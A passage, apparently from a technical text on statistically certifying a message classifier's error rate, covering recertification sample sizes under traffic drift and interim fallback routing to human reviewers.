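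Frequent drift means more labelling. A company that recertifies every month at 95% confidence has up to a 46% chance of issuing at least one invalid certificate in a year, if the samples are independent. To keep the yearly chance at or below 5%, it can limit each month's chance to a twelfth of 5%, which raises the monthly sample from 299 messages to 546. If traffic changes faster than staff can label that many messages, the certificate will apply to earlier traffic rather than current traffic.

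Until the new certificate is ready, the company should stop relying on the old number and send affected cases to the fallback. It can sometimes limit this to part of the traffic. If the change comes from one identifiable source, such as a newly launched product, a gate can send that source's messages to human reviewers. The old bound still covers the remaining messages, provided their distribution is the same as before the launch. When only the proportions of known groups change, and each group has its own valid limit, the highest of those limits holds for any mixture. In the example with medical messages, that interim limit is 5%. If that is too high, the reviewers can take over the medical messages until the labels are ready.
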